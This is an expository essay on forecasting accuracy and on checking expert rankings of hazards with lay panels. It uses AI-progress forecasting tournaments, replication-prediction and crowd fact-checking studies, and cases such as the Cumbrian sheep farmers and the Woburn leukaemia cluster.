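Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results were not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected, which raised the scores on all four tests. The evidence is therefore closer to that of a single surprise, which the specialists thought two or three times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the results had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters' (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7), which would have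 been strong evidence that the specialists understood AI better.

The specialists may also have done better on AI because they expected rapid progress from technology in general, and AI did progress rapidly. The same expectation would make forecasts less accurate in a field that had stalled. The specialists' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. The specialists were also less accurate than the superforecasters on the cost of hydrogen.

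The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse. Its typical member scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be about the third percentile of the tournament. This is the best evidence that laypeople are less accurate on such subjects, but it covers energy and weapons as well as AI, and participants had months to compare arguments. Individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

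Early results from the expert panel need more caution than the tournament's because a milestone can be scored as soon as AI reaches it, but can't be scored as missed until its deadline passes. Suppose ten milestones each have an even chance of being reached by 2030, and a forecaster correctly gives each of them 50%. In 2026, only the milestones AI has already reached can be scored, so the forecaster looks too pessimistic about AI progress on every one. The tournament's score is less open to this bias because many of its 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

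The outcomes of other questions will always depend on expert opinion. The panel's members forecast whether, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AI can outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work for a reasonable price. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. People do well on such a question by predicting what their colleagues will say. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of the answers to another question of this type after readers objected to how *Introducing LEAP* presented them.

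The tournament gives officials planning for AI almost no help in deciding whose view of the long-term danger to believe. The correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their worry about existential risk by 2100 was close to zero. The next large set of questions is due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AI has reached a general human level. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

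## Using non-experts to check an expert ranking

Officials often have to act on an expert ranking years before anyone can measure its accuracy. They can check it cheaply by asking a panel of non-experts to rank the same items. The panel can be useful even if it is less accurate than the experts, as long as it makes different mistakes.

### What agreement and dissent are worth

Suppose experts put pairs of hazards in the right order 80% of the time, and a lay panel does so 65% of the time. Neither order is more likely beforehand, and the errors are independent, so the panel is right 65% of the time whether or not the experts are. Over 100 pairs, the average results would be:

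| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts right | 52 | 28 |
| Experts wrong | 13 | 7 |

The groups agree on 59 pairs, and the experts are right about 52 of those (88%). They disagree on 41, and the experts are right about 28 of those (68%). Agreement therefore raises confidence in the experts from 80% to 88%, and disagreement lowers it to 68%.

If e is the experts' accuracy and p the panel's, the odds that the experts are right are

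agreement: e/(1 − e) × p/(1 − p)

dissent: e/(1 − e) ÷ p/(1 − p)

With these figures, the odds that the experts are right are 4 × 1.86 = 7.4 to 1 if the panel agrees with them and 4 ÷ 1.86 = 2.2 to 1 if it disagrees. Disagreement makes the experts more likely to be wrong than right only if the panel is more accurate than they are.

An official who adopted the lay panel's order whenever the two groups disagreed would correct 13 of the experts' mistakes and introduce 28 new ones. Disagreement is still a good guide to where the experts' mistakes are, because they are wrong on 32% of the disputed pairs and 12% of the agreed ones. A reviewer should therefore find more than twice as many errors per hour by checking disputed pairs rather than agreed ones.

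Dissent from several panels could justify more than a review. If two independent panels of this quality both disagree with the experts, the experts' chance of being right falls to 54%, and if three disagree, it falls to 38%. These figures don't apply to panels whose members all watch the same television news, because those panels are not independent.

The experts' 80% accuracy also depends on the subject. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) consider three advantages an expert might have in judging the risk of accidents: information other people lack, an understanding of how the system works, and general skill at extrapolating from the past. They conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves extra weight, but only where people understand the local causes of accidents well. If the experts were right only 60% of the time and the same panel disagreed with them, the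 chance that the experts were right would be 45%. The panel would probably be less accurate on such a subject too.

### Copied answers and shared mistakes

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains why counting the people who agree with an expert can mislead. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, their agreement is no evidence that he is right. The same is true of someone who follows the guru only some of the time, if that person is as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right.

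The table applies this to the panel. When the copying panels don't copy, they answer on their own with 65% accuracy. In the last two rows, the panel is still right 65% of the time overall.

| Relation between the two groups' answers | Experts' chance of being right if the panel agrees | If it dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 88% | 68% |
| Panel copies the experts on half the pairs | 83% | 68% |
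| Panel copies the experts on every pair | 80% | Never dissents |
| Panel shares 15 of the experts' 20 mistakes | 80% | 80% |
| Panel shares 18 of the experts' 20 mistakes | 78% | 89% |

The half-copying panel is right 72.5% of the time, so it looks better than an independent panel, but its agreement with the experts is weaker evidence that they are right. In the last row, agreement should slightly lower confidence in the experts, but an official who assumed the errors were independent would raise it to 88%.

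In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. If followers compared several gurus before choosing one, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable. But a panel that repeats the official ranking because it has seen no other does not provide this kind of evidence.

Shared mistakes are harder to detect than copying, because two groups can make them without any contact. In the vaccination trial, for example, both groups wrongly expected free rides to work best, though neither had copied the other. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

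A whole field can also be biased in the same direction. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose more promising drugs to study. If that doesn't explain the difference, a lay panel with no financial interest would still absorb the bias by reading the reports.

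### Replications, news stories and plays

One test of lay panels' accuracy uses replication, in which researchers repeat a published study to see whether they get the same result. According to *Predicting replicability*, large replication projects have reproduced between 36% and 62% of the findings they tested.

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019, *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology whether each of 27 social-science findings, described in plain language, would replicate. In the published version (2020), participants were right 59% of the time, or 67% when also told how strong the original evidence was. Fourteen of the 27 findings replicated, so answering yes every time would have been right 52% of the time.

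The panel was much more useful when its members agreed. They were nearly unanimous about 14 findings and right about 13 of them. They were divided about the remaining 13 findings, five of which replicated. Fourteen findings are too few for a reliable accuracy rate, but the contrast suggests that an agency should take a panel's disagreement with an expert ranking much more seriously when the panel is united than when only a narrow majority disagrees.

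Participants made only one clear mistake, about a study in which people felt worse after comparing themselves with someone whom others liked and respected. Experts and laypeople agreed on this effect, since the original researchers had reported it and laypeople found it plausible, but it did not replicate.

Plausibility may be an unusually good clue to whether a social science finding will replicate. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes researchers as concluding that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. If researchers are rewarded for surprising results, a layperson who distrusts such results will often be right, although the same distrust would have misled people about radon.

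A second study of replication, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024), compared 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates, with 98 people who had more experience of evaluating research. Participants privately estimated the chance that a claim would replicate, saw their group's estimates and reasons, discussed them, and made a second private estimate. The table shows how often each kind of group correctly predicted the results of 29 replications.

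| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced groups | 69% | 64% |
| Beginner groups | 59% | 66% |

These results are less impressive than they look, because 19 of the 29 claims replicated, and predicting success every time would have been right 66% of the time. The beginners' final estimates for all 100 claims in the study had a correlation of only 0.48 with the experienced groups' estimates, so the beginners did not simply share their opinions. But neither set of estimates was closely related to the results, so a panel can be independent of the experts and still know too little to be a useful check.

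Lay crowds did better at judging news. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues used 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected for possible fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The laypeople, 1,128 Americans from an online task platform, each rated 20 articles, reading only the headline and opening and spending about 36 seconds on each.

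The average rating of 22 laypeople, balanced between the political parties and told who had published each article, correlated at 0.66 with the average rating of three fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62. This comparison makes the laypeople look slightly better than they were, because an average of three people's ratings contains less noise than one person's. If the three fact-checkers' ratings were about equally spread out, the laypeople's correlation with a typical fact-checker would be about 0.57, which is still high for people who hadn't read the articles.

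Allen and colleagues also measured something close to how well a crowd orders pairs of articles. A crowd of 26 rated an article that most fact-checkers called true above one that most did not 86% of the time. The figure was 90 to 92% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74 to 78% for the rest. The crowd therefore did worst on the articles that most needed a second opinion, although the fact-checkers' verdict is also a less reliable standard when they disagree. Because that verdict was the only standard, a false story that deceived both groups would have counted as a correct judgement by the crowd.

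A play can't be judged true or false. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda asked a national panel of experts to assess theatre projects that had sought money on a crowdfunding website. The experts and the crowd mostly agreed. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project the experts would have rejected, and these projects turned out about as well as the ones both groups had liked.

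This suggests that a crowd can fund good proposals that experts would turn down. It is weaker evidence about the proposals that only the experts liked, because it is hard to tell how those would have turned out if the crowd had funded them. Backers are also potential ticket-buyers, so part of what they know is their own taste, an advantage that residents asked to rank chemical hazards don't have.

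### Sheep farmers and leukaemia cases

Most of these participants worked from short descriptions written by someone else. Non-experts can be a far more valuable check when they have first-hand knowledge that the experts lack.

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep in June, and expected the restrictions to last about three weeks. Its scientists had relied on studies of clay soils, which trap caesium. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, plants could still absorb the caesium, and sheep kept eating the plants. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

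The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found they had noticed mistakes in the official work. In one experiment, scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that hill sheep, which were used to roaming, would lose condition in fenced plots and spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Farmers also suspected some of the caesium had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor caught fire in 1957. Officials blamed Chernobyl, but later measurements indicated that about half of the caesium came from older sources, including the fire and weapons tests.

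The farmers had no special knowledge of how caesium behaves in peat, which scientists eventually worked out. But the farmers' dissent was informative when it concerned sheep, pasture and the history of the area. An official who treated them as a sample of public opinion about radiation would have missed that information.

In Woburn, Massachusetts, the mother of a boy with leukaemia learned in the 1970s that several other local children had the disease, and suspected the tap water. In 1979 officials closed two of the town's wells after finding industrial solvents in them. State investigators reported in 1981 that Woburn had had 12 cases of childhood leukaemia when about five would be normal, but they could not link the cases to the water. Residents then helped Harvard statisticians run a large telephone survey. The results, published in 1984, linked the wells to leukaemia.

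The sociologist Phil Brown called this "popular epidemiology". Critics objected that the volunteer interviewers might have influenced the answers. A state study in the 1990s found a higher risk of leukaemia among children whose mothers had drunk the water while pregnant, but the estimate was very imprecise because there were only about 20 cases. The residents were clearly right that there were too many cases, and probably right about the cause.

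People retell these stories because the local residents turned out to be right about so much. In 2012 Michael Goodman and colleagues reviewed 428 American investigations of suspected cancer clusters. Investigators confirmed an excess for only 13% of the cancers people were worried about, and found a clear cause in just one investigation. They may have missed some real causes, since a small town has few cases to study. Even so, local suspicion is a reason to count the cases before assuming a cause.

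### Judging the experts instead of the hazards

Laypeople can also check a ranking by asking whether the experts who made it deserve trust. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, their credentials and reputation, their interests and biases, and their past record.

Novices usually can't tell whether a technical argument is sound. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection and another doesn't, and Goldman accepts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those.

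Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence, but novices who don't know the subject seem unable to mark the expert's answers. His solution is that a technical question can become easy to answer later. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. This helps much less with a ranking of hazards whose effects will take decades to appear.

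In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), Elizabeth Anderson argues that citizens can reliably identify what trustworthy scientists agree on, even if they can't follow the science. They can find out whether someone has done research in the exact field, has a conflict of interest or a history of misleading claims, and responds to criticism or keeps repeating points that others have refuted. She thinks anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily do this for global warming.

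Yet Anderson also reports that American public opinion on global warming lagged well behind the scientific consensus. She attributes this partly to the country's political discourse, so the task could still be easy for people who attempt it. Other philosophers doubt this, because it can take expertise to tell a real refutation from a convincing imitation. Global warming is also a favourable example because citizens can look up the scientific consensus. They would find no comparable consensus on whether pesticides should rank above indoor air pollution.

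The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked in 2002 where lay participation in technical decisions should stop. They regarded the Cumbrian farmers as experts without certificates, whose experience earned them a place in the technical discussion. They argued that people without such experience should help decide what society does with the technical findings, but have no special claim to help produce them. Wynne replied that this lets the experts decide what the question is. For example, a ministry may ask how much caesium is in the meat, while a farmer asks whether the farm can survive the restrictions.

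Collins and Evans have a good argument against letting an inexperienced panel overrule specialists on a matter of fact. But a panel can still serve as a check if it adds some independent information, and the fact-checking study shows that people with no training can sometimes do this. An agency can therefore let a panel's dissent trigger a review without giving the panel a vote on the result.

### A procedure for checking a ranking

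An agency that uses a panel this way should first collect each member's judgements independently, before the panel has seen the experts' ranking or discussed its own, to guard against copying. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 Swiss students factual questions several times. When students could see each other's answers, their answers became more alike and they became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

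The ecologist Mark Burgman, in *Risk and expert judgment*, recommends a private first estimate, a discussion, and then a confidential final estimate. The agency can use the first estimates to measure agreement with the experts, and the final ones to benefit from anything people learn in the discussion. In Marcoci and colleagues' study, the beginners improved after discussion, while the experienced groups got slightly worse.

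Panel members will need some facts, and whoever writes the fact sheets can steer them. Participants in Hoogeveen and colleagues' study were more accurate when they knew how strong the original evidence was, but their agreement with the original researchers then rested partly on the same data. A reasonable compromise is to give the panel the evidence but not the experts' ranking.

The agency should compare the order of the items before their levels, so that it doesn't mistake a general tendency to guess high or low for disagreement about priorities. In the key-pressing study, the online workers' average forecast was much more accurate on order than on levels, although the vaccination trial shows that a panel can get the order wrong too. Levels still matter if the agency will use the ranking to divide a budget.

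When the expert and lay rankings differ, the agency needs to find out whether the groups disagree about the effects or about how much weight each effect deserves. Otherwise, it may treat a difference in values as a factual error. Economists and the public, for example, disagreed about a job guarantee despite making similar forecasts. A swap test can separate the two kinds of disagreement if the agency has asked both groups for their estimates and their weights. Technical review cannot settle a dispute about values, so such disputes should go to whoever is politically responsible for the decision.

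For factual disagreements, the agency should ask the panel for reasons, because a ranking alone doesn't show whether the panel has noticed something or merely shares a popular mistake. A scientist can test the claim "fenced sheep lose condition" in a few weeks, and a toxicologist can answer "chemicals cause cancer" straight away. The experts should also give reasons and reply to each of the panel's objections, since their replies are among the few things that outsiders can judge. A panel member who can't explain a suspicion may still be right, so the lack of a reason should lower the priority of a review without ruling it out.

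The last step is to send large disagreements to review. A list of ten hazards contains 45 pairs, and with the accuracy rates in the opening example, the two groups would disagree about 18 of them. Reviewing all 18 would waste much of the effort on chance differences. The agency could set a threshold in advance and review a pair only if the two groups' rankings of it differ widely, the panel is nearly unanimous, and the pair would affect a decision. If a nearly unanimous panel were right 85% of the time, the experts' chance of being right would fall from 80% to 41% when the panel disagreed with them. An agency will rarely know how accurate the panel is on a particular question, which is a reason to investigate before changing the experts' ranking.

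People other than the original experts should carry out the review, so that specialists aren't defending their own work. In Woburn, the state's investigators found no link to the wells, but outside statisticians later did. Reviewers should also examine a few randomly chosen pairs on which the experts and the panel agree. Even if the two groups' errors are independent, both are wrong about 7 of the 59 agreed pairs in the example. If the panel shares 18 of the experts' 20 mistakes, both are wrong about 18 of 81 agreed pairs. Finding these shared errors takes new evidence, such as a measurement or a trial.
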